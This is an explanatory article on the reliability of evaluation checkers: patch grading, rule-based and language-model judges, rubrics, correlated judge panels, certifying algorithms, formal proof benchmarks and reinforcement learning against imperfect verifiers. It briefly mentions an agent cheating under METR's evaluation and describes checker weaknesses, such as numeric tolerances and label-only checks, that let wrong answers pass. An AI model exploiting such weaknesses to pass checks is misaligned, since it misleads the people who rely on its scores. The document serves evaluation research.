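The right standard depends on how people will use the verdict and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a developer wants to clean the SWE-smith training data by discarding every patch that differs from the reference on an input the issue describes. By the first review, this would remove 60 wrong patches and 109 others, if we count the 18 unclear ones as right. It is worthwhile if keeping a wrong patch does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as losing a right one. Discarding every patch that differs on any input would remove the same 60 wrong patches and 470 others, so keeping a wrong patch would have to do about eight times as much harm as losing a right one. That ratio would be lower if some of the 361 unreviewed patches are wrong. A developer with plenty of data might still choose this stricter standard, because it needs no judge.

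Matching the reference's behaviour would be a bad standard for a leaderboard, because a model shouldn't lose points for choosing a different valid behaviour from a reference it has never seen. The fairest standard is the task description plus what a competent programmer could infer from the surrounding code. OpenAI's agents used the code this way to distinguish ordinary ambiguity from requirements that nobody could have guessed.

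A company that wants to know how much work an agent would save should judge passes by its own maintainers' decisions, including those about code quality. It should also measure how often they accept human patches, as METR did. Otherwise it might blame the agent for disagreements among its reviewers.

A false pass on a security patch is especially harmful because it can leave a vulnerability open while people believe it is closed. Buyers should therefore ask for more than the share of crashes stopped. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests asking vendors whether they also ran the maintainers' tests and how they counted timeouts and errors in the grading system.

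Evaluators should choose the standard before they see the results. METR already had a rule for cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Without that rule, an evaluator could have chosen either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the conclusion they preferred.

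## How reliable are answer checkers and language-model judges?

People can usually agree on the answer to a mathematics question, even if they disagree about whether a patch is good enough to merge. A checker for such questions only has to decide whether a model's answer means the same as the one in the answer key, but this is harder than it sounds because the same number can be written in many ways.

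Suppose seven islands each have a one-in-five chance of holding treasure, and a model has to find the probability that exactly four of them do. The answer key contains the fraction 448/15625. The model puts its final answer, 0.028672, in a box, which the prompt asked for so that a program could find it. A rule-based checker extracts the answer, typically by taking the contents of the last box and ignoring everything else, then normalises its format and compares it with the key. Some checkers require identical text. Others calculate both values and allow a small difference, or use algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equal.

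The decimal exactly equals the fraction, so a checker that compares values accepts it, but one that compares text rejects it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this example as a real false rejection by a rule-based checker.

Such false rejections are common. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Changing only how answers are extracted can change a model's score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

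The answer key can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of database-query tasks, 62% of which had annotation errors. When the key is wrong, even a checker that compares answers to it perfectly will reject correct answers and pass any that repeat the key's mistake.

### Rewriting a correct answer

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers with a version of metamorphic testing. Xin took answers from three sets of mathematics problems, added 2,000 synthetic ones, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period. If a checker rejects such a rewrite, the rejection is false, so nobody needs to judge the case by hand.

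| Checker | Rewrites accepted | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | refused, half of them over spaces or punctuation |
| Three-stage comparison (text, then value, then algebra) | 87.3% | no verdict, because the software couldn't read them |
| Math-Verify, set to read typesetting code | 79.9% | refused, 93% of them over spaces or punctuation |
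| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | refused, 74% of them over spaces or punctuation |

The last two rows show results for the same software library with different settings, and the verdicts differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret unless its publishers report how they configured the checker.

But these percentages don't show how often the checkers reject real answers. About half of the rewrites for the third checker changed only spaces or punctuation. By Xin's counts it accepted about 97% of the others, so it would have scored much better on a set with fewer added periods. Each checker was also tested only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the four percentages cover somewhat different sets. The results are still useful in practice, because deleting a final period is much easier than improving how a program handles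 algebra.

Xin also submitted wrong answers that differed from the key by one. Three of the checkers rejected them all. The three-stage comparison allows a relative difference of one in ten thousand, so it rejected them when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged when the right answer was 10,000 or more. If the answer to a counting question is 250,000, this rule accepts any whole number within 25 of it. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, so the tolerance accepts a mistake that models are likely to make.

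### Asking a model instead

A language-model judge can recognise that 0.028672 equals 448/15625 without a rule for converting fractions. The judge may be given the question, the response and a reference answer, and asked whether the two answers match. Without a reference answer, it has to work out whether the response is right, usually after writing out some reasoning. Some judges are *reward models*, which return a score that a developer turns into a verdict by choosing a passing mark.

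Gupta and Joshi report that the mathematics judge mentioned earlier had 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false rejections on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Its *J* therefore seems to have been about 0.50. A rule checker in the same comparison had 10.4% false rejections and no false passes.

However, in their comparison, Cai and colleagues divided the number of errors by all 500 answers, not by the number of wrong or correct ones, which they don't report for this test. The table assumes that half the answers were correct because the model that produced them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 52% on MATH-500 elsewhere in their paper.

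| | Rule checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers refused | 52 | 81 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 168 |
| False-rejection rate, if half are correct | 21% | 32% |
| False-pass rate, if half are correct | 0% | 67% |
| *J*, if half are correct | 0.79 | about 0 |

The judge's *J* is at most about 0.04 whatever the share of correct answers, so its verdicts carried almost no information. It wrongly passed one response that miscopied the question and then printed empty boxes repeatedly, when the right answer was −50. Other judges also sometimes accept answers without content.

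This judge may have been a little more accurate than the counts indicate. Cai and colleagues don't explain how they decided which answers were correct. Their published examples include a Math-Verify result, and if they used Math-Verify as the standard, some of the 168 answers counted as wrong may be correct answers that it rejected.

The same paper describes a much better judge, TinyV, a small language model that rechecks answers a rule checker has rejected. When Cai and colleagues calibrated it on such answers, it accepted 93% of the correct ones and 3% of the wrong ones, for a *J* of 0.90. A developer can run the rule checker first and use the model only on the answers the rules reject. If TinyV's rates held for the MATH-500 answers, this combination would reject only about 1.5% of correct answers and accept 3% of wrong ones.

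### Does the type of checker determine its errors?

Models, like rules, can reject too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers and passed only 2.0% of wrong ones. The wrong answers were synthetic corruptions of responses, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, so the reward model might pass more than 2.0% of wrong answers in ordinary use. A developer could lower the passing mark to accept more correct answers, but that would probably let through more wrong ones too.

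Gupta and Joshi argue that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. The cases fit the first factor well. A program that compares text wrongly rejects 0.028672, while one that compares values within a tolerance wrongly accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000. The review also cites a logic benchmark meant to test whether models could find a general rule. Its checker checked only the labels a model predicted for given examples, so models could pass by listing the labels.

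The evidence about who built the checker is weaker. The review relies on Rajan's model-written tests, most of which rejected even the reference fix. But OpenAI's audits found many human-written tests that also reject correct work, so authorship may not explain the rejections. The cases suggest that the passing mark and the kind of wrong answers in the test set also matter, and the claim leaves out both. A developer who wants to know which way a checker errs has to measure how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones, using answers like those it will grade.

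### What agreement with people measures

Developers often validate a judge by having people label some of the same answers and reporting how often the judge agrees with them. The agreement rate measures how well the judge reproduces people's verdicts, including their mistakes. If a reviewer and the judge both accept a proof because they overlooked the same gap, their verdicts count as agreement even though both are wrong.

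Even if the labels are right, a judge can agree with them often and still have a high false-pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 99% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, it passes 891 of them and rejects 40 of the 100 wrong ones. It therefore agrees with the labels 93% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge that passes every answer.

*Cohen's kappa* tries to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement *p* with the agreement *e* expected if the judge gave the same number of passes at random:

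kappa = (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here *e* is 86%, so kappa is about 0.50, which many people would call moderate agreement. But kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge:

| Share of answers that are correct | Agreement | Kappa | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
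| 10% | 46% | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The judge has the same two error rates in every row. A developer who validated it on a strong model's answers and then used it on a weak model's would badly overestimate how many of the accepted answers were correct.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish between passing wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. On a set with 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, a judge that passes all the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones has an agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.70. So does a judge that passes 70% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. The difference matters if the verdict decides whether a patch goes into a product, because only the first judge would let wrong patches through. Reporting the false-pass and false-rejection rates separately shows this difference, while *J* doesn't, since it is 0.70 for both judges. The two rates can also be used to correct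 an overall score.

### Biases and benchmark results

Some of a judge's errors are systematic. A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Evaluators can detect this position bias, which Cai and colleagues mention among the known weaknesses of judges, by swapping the order of the answers. A judge that sees only one answer can't have this bias, but its verdict may still depend on length, confident wording or similarity to its own style. An average over many answers won't reveal such a bias if the labelled answers rarely differ in the relevant way.

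*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges without a reference answer often solve the problem themselves and compare the response with their own result. On hard problems, that result is often wrong. Among the false rejections the researchers examined in the hard group, 39.1% contained a mistake of this kind. Gupta and Joshi, citing the same study, report that judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

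Recent benchmarks also show that judges are much less accurate on hard cases than on easy ones. Gupta and Joshi summarise two, both called VerifyBench. In one, general-purpose language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost about 8. In the other, models trained to check answers were more accurate than general-purpose models but failed to recognise valid variants of the reference answer.

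### Rubrics

Many tasks have no single correct answer to compare a response with. To grade medical advice, for instance, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "tells the patient to stop taking the drug", and have a judge decide whether the response meets each one.

A rubric adds another place for errors. Suppose it gives credit for recommending a blood test but doesn't mention the drug dose. A judge that gives credit to a response recommending the test and ten times the safe dose has applied the rubric correctly. A better judge wouldn't help, because the rubric is wrong, and comparing the judge with people who apply the same rubric wouldn't reveal the mistake. Someone has to compare the rubric's verdicts with an expert's opinion of the whole response.

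Judges also misapply good criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that, measured against a panel of leading models, a weak judge had 10.3% false passes and 6.8% false rejections on medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. These figures miss any errors the judge shares with the panel. RubricEval, a 2026 benchmark, tested 18 judges on criteria where verdicts had differed. On the harder half, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on met criteria and their accuracy on unmet criteria) ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

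A judge's error rates on single criteria can be a poor guide to its error rates on whole responses. Suppose the medical figures are rates per criterion, a response must meet eight criteria to pass, and the judge's errors are independent. A response that meets all eight then has a 0.932⁸, or about 57%, chance of passing, because the judge must not wrongly reject any of them. A response that misses one criterion passes about 6% of the time. The judge leans towards accepting single criteria, but its errors on whole responses are mostly wrongful rejections. Many rubrics add up points instead, in which case the result depends on the weights and the passing mark.

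### Nine judges and about two votes

If one judge is unreliable, a developer might ask several and take the majority vote. This works very well if their errors are independent, but judges can make the same errors, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much language-model judges have in common, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. The study used 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets, plus 1,000 items from a third with a related task.

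For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they go wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

On the main dataset, the average correlation between judges (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. On the other two datasets they were worth 2.35 and 2.48. With the main dataset's average correlation, adding more judges would never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

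The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items in the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Unanimous verdicts weren't very reliable either. All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the main dataset and were wrong on 29 of them, about 9%. Kohli calculates that almost none of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent.

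Part of the correlation could arise because some items are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the original correlation.

The task is still rather different from checking a solution. Kohli deliberately sampled equal numbers of items with strong and with little human disagreement, and where disagreement was strong, many annotators may also have given the "wrong" verdict. Judges of mathematics or code may share fewer errors or more. But the nine judges were also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two answers to a prompt.

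There is still a reasonable case for panels. Kohli discusses an earlier study by Verga and colleagues, in which panels of smaller, diverse models did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli attributes this to the study comparing panels with the average judge rather than the best one. The average judge is often the right comparison, because a developer without labelled answers doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel at least protects against choosing a bad one.

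It is less clear whether smarter ways of combining votes help. A method called CARE, which models what judges have in common, reportedly reduced errors by up to 25%. But the established methods Kohli tried, such as weighting judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when given the correct labels. Trust-or-Escalate uses a single judge's confidence to decide which cases to send to people, which brings in information the other models may not have.

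### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

A developer who has validated a judge may want to keep using it as the models it grades improve. Zhou and colleagues tested how the same judge performs on answers from models of different strength. They had 15 models solve problems, including 2,347 in mathematics, and judge one another's solutions without reference answers. To compare false passes, they used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so that stronger and weaker models were compared on the same problems.

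One of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The solutions came from two different models, not one model that improved during training. Nearly all the judges showed a similar trend, which also appeared in knowledge and reasoning questions.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Solutions from weak models contain contradictions or obvious slips. A strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. When they used another language model to look for surface errors, it found fewer in stronger models' solutions.

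Even if the judge passed every correct solution, a pass could multiply the odds of being correct by at most 1/0.83, or about 1.2, for the stronger model and by about 3.1 for the weaker one. If 80% of the stronger model's solutions are correct before checking, then at most about 83% of those that pass are correct, a gain of about 3 percentage points from the judge.

Using a bigger judge didn't solve the problem in these experiments. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was little more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Both judges are now old, and newer ones may reject more wrong solutions. The trend also held for judges trained to reason at length, although long reasoning helped.

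The study also found that most judges accepted well over 70% of correct solutions, and that filtering worked well for weaker models. On one group of 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind the larger Gemma2-27B before filtering, and 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

The decline should be smaller for a judge with a reliable reference answer, because a persuasive derivation doesn't change whether the final answers match. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat the decline as only a hypothesis for judges with references. For judges without references, a false-pass rate measured on last year's models probably understates the rate on this year's, so a developer needs fresh labels that include wrong answers by the new model.

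## When does a pass amount to a proof?

A judge's false-pass rate can change with the model it grades. For some tasks, though, a checker's false-pass rate has a proven upper limit, regardless of what produced the work. For others, a pass rules out error, as long as the checker works correctly.

### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications by the textbook method, or a billion if *n* is 1,000. Suppose a program returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*. Recomputing the product would take as long as the original calculation. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a much cheaper check:

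1. Flip a coin *n* times to get a column *x* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *x*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *x*.
4. Reject *C* if the two results differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes *n*² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3 million instead of a billion. A correct product always passes, because *A*(*Bx*) equals (*AB*)*x*.

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the program returns (4, 5) and (10, 8). Two of the four possible columns expose the error:

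| *x* | *A*(*Bx*) | *Cx* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (5, 8) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (9, 18) | fail |

A wrong product of any size passes with probability at most 1/2. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) prove this in *Certifying Algorithms* for arithmetic with zeros and ones, and the same idea works for ordinary numbers. If *C* is wrong, the difference *AB* − *C* contains a nonzero number *d*, say in column *j*. The check passes only if multiplying the difference by *x* gives zero in every row, including the row that contains *d*. Changing the *j*th coin flip from 0 to 1 changes the result in that row by *d*, so at most one of the flip's two values can make it zero. Whatever the other flips were, the *j*th flip therefore makes the check fail at least half the time.

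Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test with fresh coin flips reduce the limit on the chance that a wrong product passes to 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. By comparison, 20 ordinary random tests without a failure only show that a program's failure rate is below about 14%, and only for inputs like the ones tested. Freivalds' test gives a much stronger result because the randomness is in the checker, so the limit applies to the particular product being checked, even if the program is usually wrong.

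However, the coin flips must come after the program has returned its answer. In the example, someone who knew that *x* would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of *C* and still pass. The test also assumes exact arithmetic. If the program rounds its results, the checker has to tolerate small differences and may miss small errors.

One in a million is the chance that a wrong product passes, so the share of passes that are wrong also depends on how many of the submitted products are correct. If only one in a thousand is correct, about one pass in a thousand will be wrong after 20 rounds. Ten more rounds would reduce that to about one pass in a million.

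A fixed check can't offer this guarantee, because it always misses the same errors. McConnell and colleagues describe an old way to check a multiplication, which al-Khwarizmi included in his book on algebra. It adds up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left. For 12 × 13 = 156, the factors give 3 and 4, whose product, 12, reduces to 3, and 156 also reduces to 3. But 165 reduces to 3 too, so the check never catches an answer with two digits swapped. Adding the digits amounts to taking the remainder after division by 9. Dividing by 7 would catch this mistake, because 156 leaves 2 and 165 leaves 4. A checker that picks its divisor at random from a large enough set of primes catches any wrong answer with high probability.

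### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such checks. Their checker examines a program's answer to one input and may also run the program on other inputs. It has to do the following:

| The program's answers | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| Correct on every input | accepts with high probability |
| Wrong on this input | rejects with high probability |
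| Correct on this input but wrong on some others | may accept or reject |

One of their checkers tests programs that decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose a program claims that networks *G* and *H* are different. The checker secretly picks one of them by coin flip, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result is the same network as *G*. A program that is always correct will answer yes exactly when the coin chose *G*. But if *G* and *H* are the same, the shuffled network contains no information about the coin flip, so the program's answer matches it only half the time. A wrong claim therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

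If the program's output is instead that the networks are the same, the checker uses the program to match their points one by one. It then checks directly that the matching preserves every connection.

### Answers that come with evidence

McConnell and colleagues argue that programs should supply evidence for their answers. A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with each output, and a simple checker uses the certificate to confirm that the output is correct.

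*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers *a* and *b*. The algorithm returns the divisor *g* and integers *s* and *t* such that *g* = *sa* + *tb*. For 21 and 15, it might return 3 and the equation 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. The checker confirms that 3 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. No larger number can divide both, because any number that divides 21 and 15 also divides 3 × 15 − 2 × 21, which is 3. The user doesn't need to know how the algorithm found the numbers.

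A test suite checks a program on inputs with known answers, but people then rely on the program for other inputs. A certificate is evidence for the specific answer the user needs. If the checker accepts the certificate, that answer is correct even if the program has bugs that affect other inputs.

Mehlhorn and Näher adopted this approach after a failure in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991 they added a program that decides whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing lines. The algorithm was known to be correct, and they had tested the program on a small number of networks. Two years later a researcher sent them a drawing, without crossings, of a network that the program had called non-planar. They took some days to find the bug. Later versions return a certificate for either answer. The certificate for a planar network is the order of the lines around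 each point in a drawing without crossings, and for a non-planar network it is a part of the network whose structure can't be drawn without crossings.

The checker needs to be correct too. LEDA's developers thought their checkers were simple enough to be obviously correct. One of them checked programs for finding the largest possible matching in a network, which is a set of connections where no two share a point. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that an attempt at formal verification found that this checker never checked whether the connections in the matching belonged to the network, so it could accept a matching of the right size that included nonexistent connections. The researchers proved that a translation of the checker was correct, but didn't prove this for the original C++ program.

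Certificates can also be hard to find or check. McConnell and colleagues knew of none for the minimum cut, the set of connections with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. *SAT solvers*, programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, can prove that the conditions are compatible by giving an example, but proving that they aren't takes more work. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) explains that modern solvers use a form of proof that is easy to generate but harder to check than earlier forms.

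A sorting program's output must be in ascending order and contain the same elements as its input. A checker can confirm the order by reading the list once. But McConnell and colleagues point out that the most efficient way to check whether two lists contain the same elements is to sort them both, which is the task the program was supposed to do. For programs that move elements only by swapping two at a time, they suggest proving the short swap routine correct instead. The output must then have the same elements as the input, so only the order remains to be checked.

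### What a proof checker certifies

Formal verification extends this kind of proof to a whole program. A person or an AI model writes a formal statement about the program and a proof of it, and a proof checker such as Lean checks the proof. The part of Lean that does the checking is called the kernel, and Isabelle, another proof checker, has a similar design. Abdulaziz and colleagues explain that a bug in the tools around Isabelle's small kernel can't lead to a false theorem, because the kernel rejects any invalid step those tools produce.

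*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that Lean certifies that a given proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant.

If a sorting function always returns an empty list, it is easy to prove in Lean that its output is in ascending order for every input, although the function doesn't sort anything. The proof covers every possible list, but for each one it shows only what a test of the output's order would show.

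### Statements that are true for the wrong reason

A statement of the form "whenever *P* holds, *Q* holds" is true if *P* never holds. Logicians call this *vacuous truth*. For example, "every request gets a reply within three steps" is true of a chip that never receives a request. If a wiring mistake blocks all requests, this property passes verification, but the pass is no evidence of how the chip handles requests.

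In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues reported that when they verified hardware at IBM, typically about 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's surroundings. The 20% isn't an estimate for finished designs, because engineers had not yet corrected such mistakes.

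An engineer can often detect vacuity easily by replacing the conclusion "gets a reply within three steps" with something impossible and running the verification again. If the property still passes, no request ever arrives.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a similar check for mathematical proofs in Lean. The check replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. The check responded to a formalised theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. When the formal statement was translated back into ordinary language, a judge found it faithful to the original. But two of its assumptions, one about the order of the zeros and one about the list being complete, could not both be true.

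### How verified systems fail

Formal verification has greatly improved some real software, even though it can't guarantee that the specification is right. One of the best examples is CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that the code it produces behaves like the source program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used differential testing on CompCert and other compilers, with random C programs generated by their tool, Csmith.

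"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes tests that led to more than 325 bug reports to compiler developers. Every compiler tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code, including CompCert, which is partly proved correct. CompCert's wrong results came from parts that the proof didn't cover, such as the code that first processes the source program. By early 2011, tests using about six years of processor time had found no wrong-code errors in the version of CompCert then under development, and it was the only compiler tested for which that was true. CompCert had none of the optimisation errors that the tests found in all the others.

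The CompCert compiler's model of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the real processor didn't allow. The proof was valid for the modelled processor. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, caught the mistake.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, examined three verified systems. Distributed systems run on several computers that exchange messages, and they are hard to test because messages can arrive late or in an unexpected order. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

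| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, which are the rules the computers use to coordinate. In one system, the proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice. The real network could deliver duplicates, which could make the stored data inconsistent.

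The two studies suggest that testing should concentrate on a proof's assumptions. More tests of the verified parts of CompCert would probably have found few bugs, while checking the assumptions about the network revealed serious ones.

### Faults in formal benchmarks

AI developers now use Lean to test whether models can prove theorems. The problems usually start as ordinary mathematical text and are translated into formal statements, often by a language model. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five popular benchmarks and found many faulty statements, although people often assume that the scores are reliable because Lean checks the proofs.

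Their automatic tools produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the statement. Most of the rest were warnings about risky constructions, such as division by a value that might be zero. Such a construction may be harmless if another condition rules out the dangerous case.

These counts aren't error rates, because the tools examined 13 versions of the five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in total, and counted the same fault again in each version. Half of the 398 proven issues are the 199 unproven assumptions in the files of one benchmark, ProverBench. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 proven issues among its 5,560 problems.

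Some of the faults come from differences between ordinary mathematics and Lean. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. This makes the claim that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* false for natural numbers, because (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3 rather than 2. A translator who uses natural numbers where the problem needs integers can turn a true theorem into a false one without any error message.

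In a problem from CombiBench, the translator wanted to say that *N* is the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formal version required that no number below *N* be a period. But zero counts as a period of any sequence, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions were therefore impossible to satisfy, which made the theorem vacuously true.

The original problem can also be wrong, and then even a perfect translation of it will be wrong. According to one ProverBench problem, all integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* satisfy *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. But the solution *x* = 0, *y* = 1 gives √3 on the left, which isn't a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula has *x* and *u* swapped.

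Such faults can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with proven faults that made them unprovable. Two AI provers had solved none of the original versions, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. But when a translation leaves out part of the problem, the statement becomes easier to prove. Provers did worse on ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, after researchers repaired statements that were too weak.

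A weak statement can also lead people to think that an AI system has solved an open problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention Problem 124, one of the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle proved the formal version, which was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

### How often translations are wrong

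Careful human review doesn't remove all translation errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from one of the leading mathematics journals. People translated and reviewed all of them, then had AI models look for mistakes and checked what the models found. The translation was wrong in 11 cases (22%). In another 7, the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

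The team fixed these faults before releasing the dataset. AI systems have since proved 40 of the 50 statements, and nobody has reported another wrong translation. A proof shows that a statement is true, but it can't show that the statement matches the paper.

According to the same source, FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had incorporated 511 corrections of wrong translations by October 2026. That is 14 corrections per 100 statements, but the share of statements that were wrong could be lower, since one statement can need several corrections, or higher, since some errors may remain.

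Translation errors also matter when people use proofs to check ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that turns a model's answer into a formal statement and accepts the answer if it can prove the statement. Only 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct, so 15.5% were false passes even if every proof was valid.

### Testing the specification

A developer can test a specification much like a test suite, by checking that it accepts a correct program and rejects wrong ones. This is mutation testing with the specification in place of the tests. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2024), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had language models turn descriptions of functions into formal conditions on the output, then measured how many wrong versions of each function the conditions rejected. In a further experiment, such conditions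 caught 64 real bugs from the history of Java projects.

A specification can also exclude too much. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build verified software, lets an agent prove that a task is faulty. The agent can show that the reference program violates the specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that several requirements contradict each other. Without this option, the benchmark would count an impossible task as the agent's failure.

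Neither approach can replace a comparison with what people intended. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested automatic checks on mathematical statements that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The checks looked for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions without using the original text. They flagged 47 statements, 45 of which were unfaithful. But even with a looser rule that also flagged unnecessary assumptions, the checks found only about 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the ones they missed were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the original, for instance by covering a different set of numbers. Someone has to read the formal statement next to the original to recognise these.

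Language models can help with the comparison, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 both versions of 92 problems and asked about six types of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were right. The models they tested were better at noticing a missing condition than a subtle mistranslation. A person who checks the models' reports still has to understand the mathematics and Lean's conventions, though not necessarily the proof, which the kernel has already checked.

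## What happens when a system is trained against an imperfect checker?

If a checker passes a wrong answer in an evaluation, the model's score is slightly too high. If it passes the same answer in training, the model becomes more likely to give that answer again. Developers now train models on mathematics and code by reinforcement learning with the checker's verdict as the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of GRPO, a common method, roughly as follows:

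1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with positive values become more likely and answers with negative values become less likely.

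Suppose the model writes eight answers and three pass, including one wrong answer. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each pass gets a value of about +1.29 and each fail about −0.77. The wrong answer that passed gets the same +1.29 as the two right ones, and a right answer that the checker rejected would get −0.77. If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Training changes which answers the model writes next time, whereas resampling only selects among its answers.

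### Why the signal depends on J

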